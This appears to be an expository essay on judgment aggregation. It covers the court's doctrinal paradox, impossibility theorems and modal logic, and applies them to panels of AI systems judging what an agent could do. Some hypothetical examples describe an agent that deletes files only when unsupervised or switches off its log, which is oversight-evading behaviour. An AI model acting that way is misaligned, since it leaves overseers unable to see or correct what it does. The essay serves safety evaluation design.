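# Judgment aggregation for claims about what AI systems could or would do

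## The court example and the basic concepts

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected claims into one consistent set. Economists, philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists work on it, and their usual examples are courts, committees and expert panels. Majority voting on each claim, the obvious method, can produce majorities for claims that contradict each other, even when every member reasons without error. Since 2002 theorists have proved that many other methods fail in the same way. The group's members can also be AI systems, and the claims can be about what an AI system could or would do.

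### The contract case

The field's best-known example comes from two American legal scholars, Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, an article on appeal courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under contract law the defendant is liable exactly when two things are true: the parties had a valid contract, and the defendant broke it. The judges see the case like this:

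| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's row is consistent, but the bottom row is not. The court finds a valid contract, a breach, and no liability, each by two votes to one, and the third finding contradicts the first two. This happens because the first two findings have different majorities. A and C find a valid contract, B and C find a breach, and only C finds both.

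In practice a court would avoid announcing all three verdicts. It could vote only on liability, in which case the defendant would be found not liable, or it could vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results, in which case the defendant would be found liable. The name "doctrinal paradox" refers to this conflict between the two methods. A vote on liability respects every judge's final view of the case, while a vote on the issues gives the court reasons of the kind the law requires. Kornhauser and Sager thought that neither method was always better. They proposed a "metavote", in which the judges first discuss and then vote on which method to use.

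Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, dates the contract case to 1993 and the paradox's name to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone. Many surveys trace the paradox to *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986), but Mongin writes that it "does not belong to this paper at all". That is a slight overstatement, because the 1986 article discusses, near its end, a criminal appeal with two grounds for reversal, a coerced confession and a badly selected jury. Two of the three judges think the trial was unfair, but on different grounds, so a majority rejects each ground. The appeal has the same structure as the contract case, except that either ground is enough for reversal, while the contract case requires both conditions.

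### From courts to groups in general

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) moves the example from a court to a workplace. Employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious and the protection would work, and their votes form the same pattern as the judges'. Pettit renamed the problem the "discursive dilemma". He called it "discursive" because it can arise wherever a group judges on the basis of reasons, even without a legal doctrine. He thought "dilemma" was more accurate than "paradox" because the group must choose between two options that both have drawbacks.

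A version with a third premise shows the drawback of deciding by majority vote on each premise more clearly. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) adds the question of whether the employees can bear the loss of pay. Each of three employees accepts a different two of the three premises, so each votes against the sacrifice. Yet every premise has a majority, so a group that decides by voting on the premises makes a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

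List and Pettit also changed the problem from comparing two methods of reaching a verdict, as Kornhauser and Sager had done, to asking whether the whole set of claims that a majority accepts is consistent. Their approach doesn't require knowing which claims are premises and which is the conclusion. Mongin thinks that legal theory loses something by this change, because the issues and the verdict play different roles in a court, and because a legal doctrine may be more like a command than a claim on which judges vote. For claims about AI systems the loss seems small, since no doctrine settles in advance which of them are the premises.

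### Agendas, judgment sets and aggregation rules

An *agenda* is the set of claims that the group has to judge, together with their negations. The court's agenda has six members: valid contract, no valid contract, breach, no breach, liable, not liable. Mongin adds the legal rule and its negation, so that the judges vote on the law as well. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) instead treats the rule as a background constraint that no judge may deny. List's version suits claims about possibility and necessity better, because logic alone connects many of those claims, so there is no connecting rule to vote on.

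A *judgment set* contains the claims that one judge accepts. Judge A's is "valid contract, no breach, not liable". A judgment set is *rational* if it is consistent and takes a side on every claim. Acceptance has no degrees, so a judge who thinks a breach is 70 percent likely must still answer yes or no. The court's agenda allows only four rational judgment sets, because the answers on contract and breach determine the answer on liability.

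An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes one judgment set from each judge and returns one for the group. One such rule is majority voting on each claim, and another is voting on the two issues and deriving the verdict on liability from the results. A rule has to work for every combination of rational judgment sets the judges might submit. With three judges and four possible sets, there are 64 combinations. Majority voting on each claim gives a contradictory result in six of them, which are the six ways to assign the table's three rows to the three judges. Although these are few, a court cannot know beforehand whether its next case will be one of them.

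A *minimal inconsistent set* is a set of claims that cannot all be true, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. In the court case, "valid contract, breach, not liable" is one, because any two of these claims can be true together. The set "no valid contract, no breach, liable" is inconsistent but not minimal, since "no breach" and "liable" already conflict.

List reports that majority voting can produce contradictions if the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more claims. Two claims that each have a majority cannot contradict each other directly, because any two majorities of the same court share at least one judge, and that judge accepts both claims. But three majorities may have no judge who belongs to all three, as happens in the contract case.

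### The 2002 theorem

Would some other rule do better? List and Pettit proved that no rule of a certain broad kind does. Suppose that the agenda contains two logically unconnected claims, the claim that both are true, and the negations. Suppose also that the rule meets three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: it works for every combination of rational judgment sets.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which judge handed in which set.
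- *Systematicity*: if the same judges accept two claims, the group treats those two claims alike, and it applies the same standard from case to case.

Under the theorem's conditions, some combinations of members' judgment sets produce a group judgment set that is not rational. The theorem covers majority voting, two-thirds majorities, unanimity requirements and any other rule that decides every claim in the same way, based only on how many members accept it.

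The court example contains nearly the whole proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a claim depends only on how many judges accept it. In the table, "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must hold that there was no valid contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which is also a contradiction. For a larger court with an odd number of judges, we can add the extra judges in pairs, one who accepts the contract, the breach and liability, and one who rejects all of these. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims in the table, so the same contradiction follows. If the number of judges is even, half may accept that the contract is valid and half may deny it. The claim and its negation then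 have equal support, and the court must accept both or neither.

So a group that wants consistency has to give something up, and List and Pettit discussed the options. The group might talk until its members' views align, give one member the authority to decide, give some claims priority over others, or leave some questions open.

Systematicity is the most debatable of the conditions because it combines two demands. The first, *independence*, is that the group's verdict on a claim depends only on the judges' verdicts on that claim. The second is that the same standard applies to every claim, but a court might, for example, want broader agreement to find someone liable than to find that a contract was valid. Later work therefore mostly kept independence and dropped the second demand.

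Suppose Judge A now finds no valid contract, but still finds no breach and no liability. No judge's verdict on liability has changed. But a court that votes on the issues now has a majority against the contract, so its verdict changes from liable to not liable. Voting on the issues therefore violates independence, while majority voting on each claim satisfies it.

Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, defends independence as a protection against manipulation. Without it, whoever draws up the agenda may be able to change the verdict on one claim by adding or removing others. Mongin also notes that the protection is incomplete, because the choice of language used to state the claims can still affect the result.

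*Unanimity* is the condition that the group accepts whatever all the judges accept. If all three judges find a breach, so does the court. The employees who base the group's decision on three premises violate this condition, because the group makes a sacrifice that all of them reject. *Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe 2007) uses a seemingly weaker version that applies only when all the judges submit the same complete judgment set. Given independence, the two versions are equivalent, because if all the judges find a breach but disagree about the contract, the court must give the same verdict on breach as it would if they agreed about everything.

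A *dictatorship* is a rule under which the group's judgment set always equals that of one fixed judge. When the court votes on the issues, its verdicts in the table match Judge C's, but C is a dictator only if the court's verdicts would match C's in all 64 combinations. Dictatorships satisfy unanimity and independence and never produce a contradiction. On agendas with rich enough logical links, they are the only rules that meet all three conditions.

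Whether a dictatorship is bad depends on what the group is for. In a footnote to their 1986 article, Kornhauser and Sager remark that dictatorship by one judge would be desirable if that judge were infallible, and might be if that judge were known to be far more competent than the rest. Unanimity and independence concern how the group's verdicts depend on its members' verdicts, not whether the verdicts are true.

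### Claims about what is possible or necessary

The court's claims are about what happened. A *modal claim* is about what is possible or necessary, or about what would happen. For example, "the system could delete a file" is a modal claim, while "the system deleted a file" is an ordinary one.

Logicians usually explain such claims using situations, also called possible worlds. On the standard account, which PhilPapers' *Semantics for Modal Logic* summarises, "possibly A" is true in a situation if A is true in at least one situation reachable from it, and "necessarily A" is true if A is true in every situation reachable from it. The symbols are a diamond for "possibly" (◇A) and a box for "necessarily" (□A). A *frame* is a set of situations together with a statement of which can be reached from which.

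A small frame has three situations: the start, when an operator gives an AI agent a task, a supervised phase, and an unsupervised phase. The start can lead to either phase. The supervised phase can lead only to the unsupervised phase, and nothing follows the unsupervised phase. Let D be the claim that the agent deletes a file, and suppose it does so only when unsupervised.

| Situation | Reachable from it | D | ◇D | □D |
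|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | supervised, unsupervised | false | true | false |
| Supervised | unsupervised | false | true | true |
| Unsupervised | none | true | false | true |

At the start, the system could delete a file, because it does so in one reachable situation, but it doesn't have to, because it doesn't do so in the other. In the supervised phase, □D is true although D is false, because the only reachable situation is the unsupervised one. In the last row, nothing is reachable, so ◇D is false even while the system is deleting a file, and □D is true because there is no counterexample. Both of these odd results disappear if every situation can also reach itself, which logicians often require. Whether to require it depends on whether "reachable" situations are, for example, the later steps of a run or all the settings in which an operator might place the system. Two judges who disagree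 about ◇D may therefore disagree about what the system does in some situation, or about whether that situation is reachable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* notes that the box works much like "all" and the diamond like "some". "Possibly D" means "not necessarily not D", just as "some" means "not all not". "Necessarily both A and B" is equivalent to "necessarily A and necessarily B". Claims of the form "the system would do A if B happened" need more than these two operators.

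### The question for AI systems

The definitions of an agenda and an aggregation rule allow claims about what could or would happen, as well as claims about what has happened. List notes that the theory needs only a language with negation and a notion of consistency that meets a few standard conditions, and modal logics qualify. The contract case therefore has a counterpart for such claims. Suppose three AI systems judge three claims about what an agent would do in every reachable situation: that it would ask permission before deleting a file, that it would keep a log, and that it would do both. If the first system accepts only the first claim, the second only the second, and the third all three, the majority verdicts contradict each other as the court's did. Here the third claim follows from the first two by logic alone, whereas the court's example also relied on contract law.

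Majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments even when a group judges only what is possible. List (2006), in *Which worlds are possible?*, considers a group that must decide which of three or more worlds are possible, given that at least one is and at least one isn't. If three judges each think a different one of three worlds is the only possible one, a majority rejects each world, which contradicts the assumption that at least one is possible. List shows that here too only a dictatorship satisfies unanimity and independence.

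Several AI systems answer yes-or-no questions about what a named system could or would do, and someone, perhaps a developer deciding whether to release it, wants to combine their answers into one consistent report. The answers are judgments in Kornhauser and Sager's sense, not preferences, because if two systems disagree about whether a third could delete a file, at least one of them is wrong. The problem is to determine which rules can produce such a report, and for which collections of modal claims a dictatorship is the only one that satisfies unanimity and independence. In the basic case, all the systems on the panel judge the same system. When each reports only on itself, they answer different questions, so that case is treated after the basic one.

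## When the links between claims force a dictatorship

A group that gives up majority voting can still try many other rules, such as higher thresholds, weighted votes, or a different method for each claim. The theorem in this section, which Mongin calls the "canonical" theorem of the field, identifies the agendas on which none of these helps. It concerns aggregation rules that meet four conditions: universal domain, unanimity, independence and *collective rationality*, which means that the group's judgment set is always rational.

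If the agenda is *strongly connected*, a condition on the logical links between its claims, only dictatorships meet all four conditions. If it isn't, some rule other than a dictatorship meets them, at least when the agenda is finite and there are three or more judges.

Three pairs of authors contributed to this result. Nehring and Puppe proved an earlier version in a 2002 manuscript and published it in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (2010). Their version has a fifth condition, *monotonicity*, under which extra support for a claim never makes the group switch from accepting it to rejecting it. Dietrich and List removed monotonicity in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (2005, published in a journal in 2007) and proved that only dictatorships remain on a strongly connected agenda. Dokow and Holzman independently proved both directions in *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (2010), after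 presenting their work at a conference in 2004.

### Three conditions on the agenda

In the court case, a valid contract and a breach together make the defendant liable, but a valid contract alone does not. This is an example of conditional entailment. A claim p *conditionally entails* a claim q if p entails q together with some other claims from the agenda, where these added claims are consistent with p and, separately, with the negation of q. The first condition rules out added claims that contradict p, since anything follows from a contradiction. The second rules out added claims that entail q without p. Ordinary entailment between two claims also counts, because p may need no added claims.

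An agenda is strongly connected if it meets three conditions:

- It contains a minimal inconsistent set of at least three claims.
- It contains a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent if we negate some even number of its claims.
- For any two claims p and q on the agenda, a chain of conditional entailments leads from p to q. That is, p conditionally entails some claim, which conditionally entails another, and so on until q.

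The sets in the first two conditions can be different. Dietrich and List (2013) show in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* that replacing "some even number" with "two" in the second condition gives an equivalent condition.

The third condition, the chain condition, is the most demanding because it requires a chain even from each claim to its own negation. It also makes the first condition redundant. If every minimal inconsistent set had only two claims, no conditional entailment would need helpers, so a chain from a claim to its negation would mean that the claim entails its own negation, which is impossible for any claim that could be true.

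The second condition excludes a small family of agendas on which the links between claims only constrain whether the number of accepted claims is odd or even. Consider three claims about an AI agent: that it asks permission, that it keeps a log, and that it does one exactly when it does the other. It is rational to accept any one of these claims or all three, but no other combination. Suppose the group accepts a claim exactly when an odd number of its three judges do. Each rational judge accepts an odd number of claims, so the total number of acceptances is odd, and so is the number of claims the group accepts. The group's judgments are therefore always rational, and no judge is a dictator.

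The rule is strange, though, because the group accepts a claim when only one judge accepts it but rejects it when a second judge does too. Dokow and Holzman proved that such parity rules are the only alternatives to dictatorship on agendas that meet the chain condition but not the second condition. Monotonicity rules them out, which is why Nehring and Puppe's theorem requires only the chain condition. With two judges, the exception disappears even without monotonicity, because a parity rule must count an odd number of judges, so it can count only one, and that judge is a dictator.

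In *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, Filmus (2025) has since extended the theorem to rules that need not satisfy unanimity and written the main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The best-known theorem about group decisions, proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951, concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. Arrow required that the group prefer a to b if every voter does, and that the group's ranking of a and b depend only on how the voters rank those two. Only dictatorships meet both requirements for every combination of rankings. The requirements are versions of unanimity and independence, so Arrow's theorem follows from the general theorem if the claims that make up a ranking form a strongly connected agenda.

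With three options and no ties, the agenda has six claims: "a is better than b", "b is better than c", "c is better than a", and their negations, which are the same claims with the options swapped. There are eight ways to accept or reject the first three claims. Two of them are cycles (a over b, b over c, c over a, or the reverse), and the other six are the possible rankings.

Each circle is a minimal inconsistent set of three claims, so the first condition holds. If we reverse the first two claims of the first circle, we get b over a, c over b and c over a, which is the ranking c, b, a. So the second condition holds as well. For the chain condition, six conditional entailments are enough:

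| Starting claim | Helper | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | b over c | a over c |
| a over c | b over a | b over c |
| b over c | c over a | b over a |
| b over a | c over b | c over a |
| c over a | a over b | c over b |
| c over b | a over c | a over b |

Each row's conclusion is the starting claim of the next row, and the last row leads back to the first, so a chain runs from any of the six claims to any other. With more than three options, any three have a loop like this one, and the loops connect because they share claims.

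This derivation covers only rankings without ties. If ties are possible, "a is at least as good as b" and "b is at least as good as a" are separate claims. Arrow let the group use the voters' verdicts on both when it compares a and b, but under independence the group can't use the verdicts on one claim to decide the other. Dietrich and List therefore obtain a theorem slightly weaker than Arrow's for rankings with ties. Dokow and Holzman derived Arrow's full theorem in a later paper by letting judges abstain on some claims.

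### How the proof works

Dietrich and List's proof is about coalitions of judges. A coalition *wins* for a claim if the group accepts the claim when all the coalition's members accept it and everyone else rejects it. By independence, the judges' views on other claims don't affect this.

The first step is to show that the same coalitions win for every claim. Suppose that p conditionally entails q with the help of some other claims, and that a coalition C wins for p. Let the members of C accept p, q and the helpers, and let everyone else accept the helpers but reject p and q. The two provisos in the definition guarantee that both positions are consistent. The group accepts the helpers by unanimity, and it accepts p because C wins for p, so it must accept q. But only the members of C accept q, so C wins for q too. A strongly connected agenda has a chain of conditional entailments from every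 claim to every other, so repeating this argument along the chains shows that C wins for every claim.

It follows that if we divide the judges into two camps, exactly one camp wins. If one camp accepts p and the other accepts its negation, the group has to side with one of them. The coalition of all the judges wins, by unanimity, and the empty coalition doesn't.

Next, a winning coalition still wins if more judges join it. Suppose instead that a coalition C wins but a larger coalition containing C does not. Then the judges outside the larger coalition win. Take a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent if we negate two of its claims, p and q. Let the members of C reject only p, the outsiders reject only q, and the judges added to C reject both p and q. Then C alone accepts q, the outsiders alone accept p, and everyone accepts the remaining claims. Since C and the outsiders both win,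 the group accepts the whole inconsistent set, which collective rationality forbids.

The crucial step is that when two coalitions win, the judges who belong to both of them win without the others. We can see this on Arrow's agenda. Let C and E be winning coalitions, and suppose that the judges rank the options as follows:

| Judges | Ranking | b over c? | c over a? | b over a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
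| In both C and E | b, c, a | yes | yes | yes |
| In E but not in C | a, b, c | yes | no | no |
| Not in E | c, a, b | no | yes | no |

The members of E, and nobody else, put b over c, so the group does too. All the members of C put c over a, possibly with some others. A winning coalition still wins when others join it, so the group also puts c over a. It must then put b over a. Only the judges in the first row put b over a, so they are a winning coalition. The yeses and noes are the same as those of the three judges in the contract case. The argument works for any minimal inconsistent set of three or more claims, with each of the three groups of judges rejecting a different claim.

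Finally, applying the previous step repeatedly shows that the judges who belong to every winning coalition form a winning coalition themselves, so there must be at least one such judge. Let J be one of them. The judges other than J cannot win, because J belongs to every winning coalition. So J wins alone, and every coalition that includes J also wins, which makes J a dictator.

Dietrich and List think the theorem is mainly useful for showing which conditions a group must relax. Independence is the usual candidate, and a court that votes on the issues has already relaxed it. But voting on the issues may give a judge a reason to lie. In the contract case, Judge A, who thinks the defendant is not liable, can bring about that verdict by falsely denying that the contract was valid.

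### Why the court needs no dictator

The court's agenda meets the first two conditions. Its minimal inconsistent set "valid contract, breach, not liable" has three claims and becomes consistent if we negate the first two. But it fails the chain condition.

Dokow and Holzman list the ten conditional entailments between the court's six claims. Three of the claims are yes-claims ("valid contract", "breach" and "liable"), and the other three are their negations, the no-claims. Four entailments lead from one yes-claim to another, as when liability entails a breach, and four lead from one no-claim to another. The other two lead from a yes-claim to a no-claim. Given that the defendant is not liable, a valid contract means there was no breach, and a breach means there was no valid contract. None of the ten leads from a no-claim to a yes-claim, so rejecting one yes-claim never commits a judge to accepting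 another, whatever else the judge thinks.

So there must be a rule other than dictatorship that meets the four conditions. Under one such rule, the court accepts a yes-claim only if all the judges accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. In the contract case, the court then finds no valid contract, no breach and no liability, and these findings are consistent.

Dietrich and List (2005), in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, point out that majority voting on rankings can produce a cycle as soon as there are three options, which is also when Arrow's theorem begins to apply. But for judgments in general, majority voting can fail on agendas where other independent rules succeed. Dokow and Holzman suggest that this may be why List and Pettit used the stronger condition of systematicity in their 2002 theorem.

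The court's cautious rule no longer works if the judges must also say whether at least one of the two requirements, contract and breach, is met. Their other answers already determine this one, so there are still only four rational judgment sets. But rejecting one claim can now commit a judge to accepting another, because a judge who thinks that at least one requirement is met and that there was no valid contract must accept that there was a breach. Dokow and Holzman show that on this agenda only dictatorships remain. In the contract case, all three judges accept that at least one requirement is met, so under the cautious rule the court must accept this too, although it rejects both requirements.

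A similar change is to let the judges vote on the legal rule as well. Mongin shows that this agenda is also strongly connected. Whether the court can avoid a dictator therefore depends on whether we put the rule on the agenda or treat it as fixed, as List does.

### A quick test

Checking the chain condition can take a while, but the court's cautious rule suggests a faster way to show that an agenda doesn't force a dictatorship.

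We choose one claim from each pair of a claim and its negation to count as positive. The agenda passes the test if, for every two rational judgment sets, keeping the positive claims that both contain and negating all the other positive claims gives another rational judgment set. The group can then use the rule "accept a positive claim if every judge accepts it, and otherwise accept its negation". With two judges, the test guarantees that the group's judgment set is rational. With more, we can combine the first two judges' sets, combine the result with the third judge's, and so on. The rule satisfies unanimity and independence, and it has no dictator, because any judge can prevent the group from accepting a positive claim that another judge accepts.

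The court has four rational judgment sets, so there are six pairs to check. The only pair that isn't obvious is a judge who finds only a contract and a judge who finds only a breach. They share no positive claims, so the result is no contract, no breach and no liability, which is rational. Suppose the agenda also includes "at least one requirement is met". Both judges accept this claim, so the result includes it, but it contradicts "no contract" and "no breach", and the agenda fails.

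It can matter which claims we count as positive. Nehring and Puppe consider voters who elect a committee by judging, for each candidate, whether they should be on it. If the committee must have at least one member, the rule "elect only those whom everyone supports" can leave it empty. But if we count the rejections as positive, the agenda passes, and the voters can use the rule "reject only those whom everyone rejects". If there are three or more candidates and at least one must also stay off the committee, no choice of positive claims works, and only dictatorships remain.

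Nehring and Puppe also state the test in terms of minimal inconsistent sets. The negations of the positive claims form the *default*, since the group accepts each one unless all the judges reject it. If the default is a rational judgment set, the rule is consistent exactly when no minimal inconsistent set contains more than one default claim. Besides the pairs of a claim and its negation, the court has three minimal inconsistent sets, which are "valid contract, breach, not liable", "no valid contract, liable" and "no breach, liable". Each contains exactly one default claim. The court had no other option, because the first set contains at least two claims from any other rational default.

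An agenda can fail the test for every choice of positive claims and still not force a dictatorship. The agenda about asking permission and keeping a log fails, but it allows parity rules. An agenda made up of two unrelated rankings also fails, but it allows a rule with one dictator for each ranking, which is little better than a single dictator. Nehring and Puppe's results, together with those in Dietrich and List's 2013 paper, imply that if the number of judges is even, an agenda that fails for every choice has no rule that meets the four conditions and treats all the judges alike. This may matter more in practice than whether the agenda forces a dictatorship.

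### Oligarchic rules

The court could also apply its cautious rule to only a fixed group of its judges, the oligarchs, and ignore the rest. This is an *oligarchic rule*. The court accepts a default claim if at least one oligarch accepts it, and any other claim only if all the oligarchs do. This is the rule from the quick test if every judge is an oligarch, and a dictatorship if only one is.

According to Dokow and Holzman, the court's agenda allows no other rules that meet the four conditions. A court with three judges therefore has exactly seven rules to choose from: three dictatorships, three rules under which two judges decide, and one under which all three decide, which is the only rule that treats the judges alike.

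Dietrich and List give general conditions under which only oligarchic rules remain. The agenda must meet the second condition and a weaker chain condition. The weaker condition requires that, for any two claims p and q, chains run in both directions either between p and q or between p and the negation of q. The court's agenda qualifies because chains run both ways between any two yes-claims.

Oligarchic rules let each oligarch veto any claim outside the default, so adding oligarchs makes the group fall back on the default more often. If each of ten judges recognises a true claim 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all ten accept it only about 35 percent of the time. These rules also favour a default claim over its negation. If the court insists on treating the two alike, only the three dictatorships are left.

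Mongin reports that letting the group leave some questions open helps only a little. Suppose the group must accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts, but need not take a side on every claim. On a strongly connected agenda, the only rules that satisfy unanimity and independence are then oligarchies of a slightly different kind, in which the group accepts what all the oligarchs accept and leaves open whatever they disagree about. If every judge is an oligarch, the group accepts only the claims that all the judges accept.

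### Other subjects and other logics

The proof uses only facts about which sets of claims are consistent, and it never matters what the claims are about. Dietrich (2004), in *A generalised model of judgment aggregation*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2007, built a model on this observation. Earlier work had mostly used classical propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which has no way to express possibility or necessity. In Dietrich's model, a logic is any collection of sentences in which every sentence has a negation, together with a relation of entailment that meets three conditions:

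- Every claim entails itself.
- If some claims entail a conclusion, they still entail it when we add more claims.
- The empty set is consistent, and we can extend any consistent set of claims to a consistent set that takes a side on every sentence.

The third condition justifies each step of the proof that involves assigning a few consistent views to a judge and assuming that some rational judgment set contains them. The second condition excludes reasoning in which new information can cancel a conclusion, such as inferring from many black ravens that all ravens are black. These three conditions are enough for a finite agenda.

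Dietrich shows that many logics meet these requirements. These logics include S5, a modal logic in which "necessarily" means "in every possible situation", and the logics in which it means "in every situation reachable from this one". Logics for conditional claims, the logic of rankings and some logics for vague claims also qualify. The theorem therefore applies to claims about what an AI system could or would do, provided the agenda meets the same three conditions.

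Such claims don't always force a dictatorship, though. The earlier claims about whether an agent would ask permission, keep a log, and do both in every reachable situation are linked in the same way as the court's claims, so AI systems that judge them can use an oligarchic rule without a dictator.

By contrast, List's example of three worlds, at least one possible and at least one impossible, has the same links as Arrow's agenda. Each judge can give any combination of answers except three yeses or three noes. If we ask about rankings with "a over b?", "b over c?" and "c over a?", those two combinations are cyclic. Nehring and Puppe describe the six rankings of three options by the other six combinations. So for three worlds, List's result and Arrow's theorem for three options are the same theorem about different subjects.

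The links between claims can also change while the subject stays the same. *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) studies groups that judge which options are acceptable choices from which menus. One consistency requirement is that an acceptable choice from a menu must remain acceptable if other options are removed. Another is that an option acceptable in each of two menus must be acceptable in the combined menu. If the judges and the group must meet both requirements, the only possible rules are dictatorships, but some other requirements allow oligarchic rules.

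Even the choice of logic can change the links. When the court's judges vote on the legal rule, in Mongin's result a judge who rejects the rule and finds no valid contract must find the defendant liable. This odd consequence arises because, in propositional logic, an "if and only if" claim is false only when its two sides differ in the actual case. Dietrich thinks that conditional claims usually concern other possible cases as well. On that reading, a judge can reject the rule and still hold any view about this defendant, so rejecting the rule never helps to entail anything. The chain condition then fails, and the judges can vote on the rule without a dictator.

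## What a system could do: combined actions and lists of behaviours

Changing "does" to "could do" can also remove logical links between claims. Suppose a panel of three AI systems judges an agent that looks after a company's files. The agenda consists of three claims and their negations: the agent could delete a file without permission, it could switch off its log, and it could do both at once. "Could" has the same meaning as before, which is also the meaning of "possibly" in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026). "At once" means in the same reachable situation. The analysis of this agenda is an original application of the definitions, not a published theorem.

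| | Could delete a file? | Could switch off its log? | Could do both at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | yes | no | no |
| System B | no | yes | no |
| System C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The yeses and noes are the same as in the contract case, but here the last row is consistent because the first two claims don't entail the third. The agent may delete files in one situation and switch off its log in another, and never do both together.

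Each judge can choose from five rational judgment sets, the four that match the court's and the one in the last row. The fifth is rational only if at least two situations are reachable. If only one is reachable, the agent could do something exactly when it does it in that situation, so the links are the same as in the court example.

Apart from the pairs of a claim and its negation, the agenda has only two minimal inconsistent sets. Both contain "could do both at once", one with "could not delete a file" and the other with "could not switch off its log". Each set has two members, and any two majorities share a judge, so an odd-numbered panel that votes on each claim never contradicts itself. With three judges, majority voting gives a consistent result for all 125 combinations of judgment sets. Nagai and Ono remark that one might expect modal words to loosen the links between claims, and "could"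 does so on this agenda.

The panel's report may still be a poor guide. In the table, it describes an agent that doesn't match any of the three judges' answers. System A's "no" on the combination follows from its "no" on the log, and System B's follows from its "no" on deleting files. The panel accepts that each action is possible, so it has neither of these reasons for its own "no". If deleting files with the log off is the main danger, a developer has little reason to be reassured by that "no", but can see the problem only in the individual answers.

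### Setting the thresholds

Methods other than majority voting also work on this agenda. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies *quota rules*, under which the group accepts a claim when the number of judges who accept it reaches a threshold, which can differ from claim to claim. The paper proves that a quota rule is consistent exactly when, for every minimal inconsistent set, the thresholds of its claims add up to more than n(z − 1), where n is the number of judges and z the number of claims in the set. This condition guarantees consistency because a consistent judge accepts at most z − 1 of the claims, so the n judges together supply at most n(z − 1) acceptances, which is too few to reach all the thresholds.

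For the panel to accept exactly one of a claim and its negation, their two thresholds must add up to n + 1. On the two-action agenda, the panel then never contradicts itself as long as the threshold for "could do both at once" is at least as high as the threshold for each single action. Any judge who accepts the combination also accepts both actions, so each action has at least as many supporters as the combination.

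A developer might instead want to accept the combination if just one judge does, because it is more dangerous, while requiring two judges for each single action. But if one of three judges accepts all three claims and the others accept none, the panel reports that the agent could do both actions at once but could not do either of them.

If all three "could" claims have the same threshold, any shared threshold from one to n is safe. This also allows a panel to settle ties. A panel of four, for example, can accept a "could" claim whenever at least two members do.

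The result depends on what else is on the agenda. Suppose the panel must also judge whether the agent could delete a file and leave its log on. An agent that could delete a file must be able to do it with the log either off or on. So "could delete a file", "could not do both at once" and "could not delete a file and leave its log on" form a minimal inconsistent set of three claims. Majorities accept all three if one judge thinks the agent could delete files only with the log off, another thinks it could only with the log on, and the third thinks it could not delete files at all.

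### "Always" and "at least one"

Claims about what a system always does can follow the same pattern as the court example. Majorities can accept "always asks permission" and "always keeps its log" but reject "always does both".

Replacing "always" with "in at least 90 percent of runs" removes this contradiction. An agent may ask permission in 90 percent of its runs and keep its log in 90 percent, but do both in only 80 percent. The two single claims therefore no longer entail the claim about both, though it still entails each of them. These are the same links as for "could do both at once". Dietrich similarly points out that two things can each be probable without being probable together. An odd-numbered panel can thus safely vote by majority on what the agent nearly always does. Since nobody can test every reachable situation, the weaker claim may also be the one the evidence supports.

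Now let the third claim be that the agent could do *at least one* of the two things: delete a file without permission or switch off its log. This claim is true exactly when at least one of the single claims is true.

| | Could delete a file? | Could switch off its log? | Could do at least one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | yes | no | yes |
| System B | no | yes | yes |
| System C | no | no | no |
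| Majority | no | no | yes |

If we swap every yes and no in this table, we get the table of the contract case, because each "could" claim here is the negation of an "always" claim there. The agent could delete a file without permission exactly when it doesn't always ask, and it could switch off its log exactly when it doesn't always keep it. It could do at least one of these things exactly when it doesn't always both ask permission and keep its log.

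Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, determine which rules are possible for both forms. They require independence, that extra support never counts against a claim, and that every rational judgment set can be the outcome. For two independent claims and the claim that both are true, only the court's oligarchic rules meet these requirements, with "no" as the default for all three claims. If the third claim is instead that at least one of the two is true, the default is "yes" for all three. If the panel treats its members alike, all of them are oligarchs. The panel then accepts "always asks permission" only if every member does, and it accepts "could delete a file without permission" if at least one member does.

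"Never does harm" is the negation of "could do harm", and the panel must accept one of the two. If it accepts "never does harm" only when all the judges do, it must accept "could do harm" whenever at least one judge does. A developer who requires unanimous reassurance therefore follows the same policy as one who acts on any single warning. We can call this policy the any-one rule.

The reverse policy, accepting "could do harm" only when all the judges do, leads to contradictions. Suppose one judge thinks a system could do only the first of two harms, and the other judge thinks it could do only the second. Both accept that the system could do at least one of the harms, so the panel accepts this too, but it rejects the claim that the system could do the first and the claim that it could do the second.

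The any-one rule has a price, because one mistaken judge can condemn a safe agent. Suppose that five judges look for one kind of harm. Each judge misses a real possibility 30 percent of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe agent 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, which is a generous assumption for AI systems with similar training, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Dangerous agents missed | Safe agents condemned |
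|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 0.2 percent | 23 percent |
| Majority | 16 percent | 0.1 percent |

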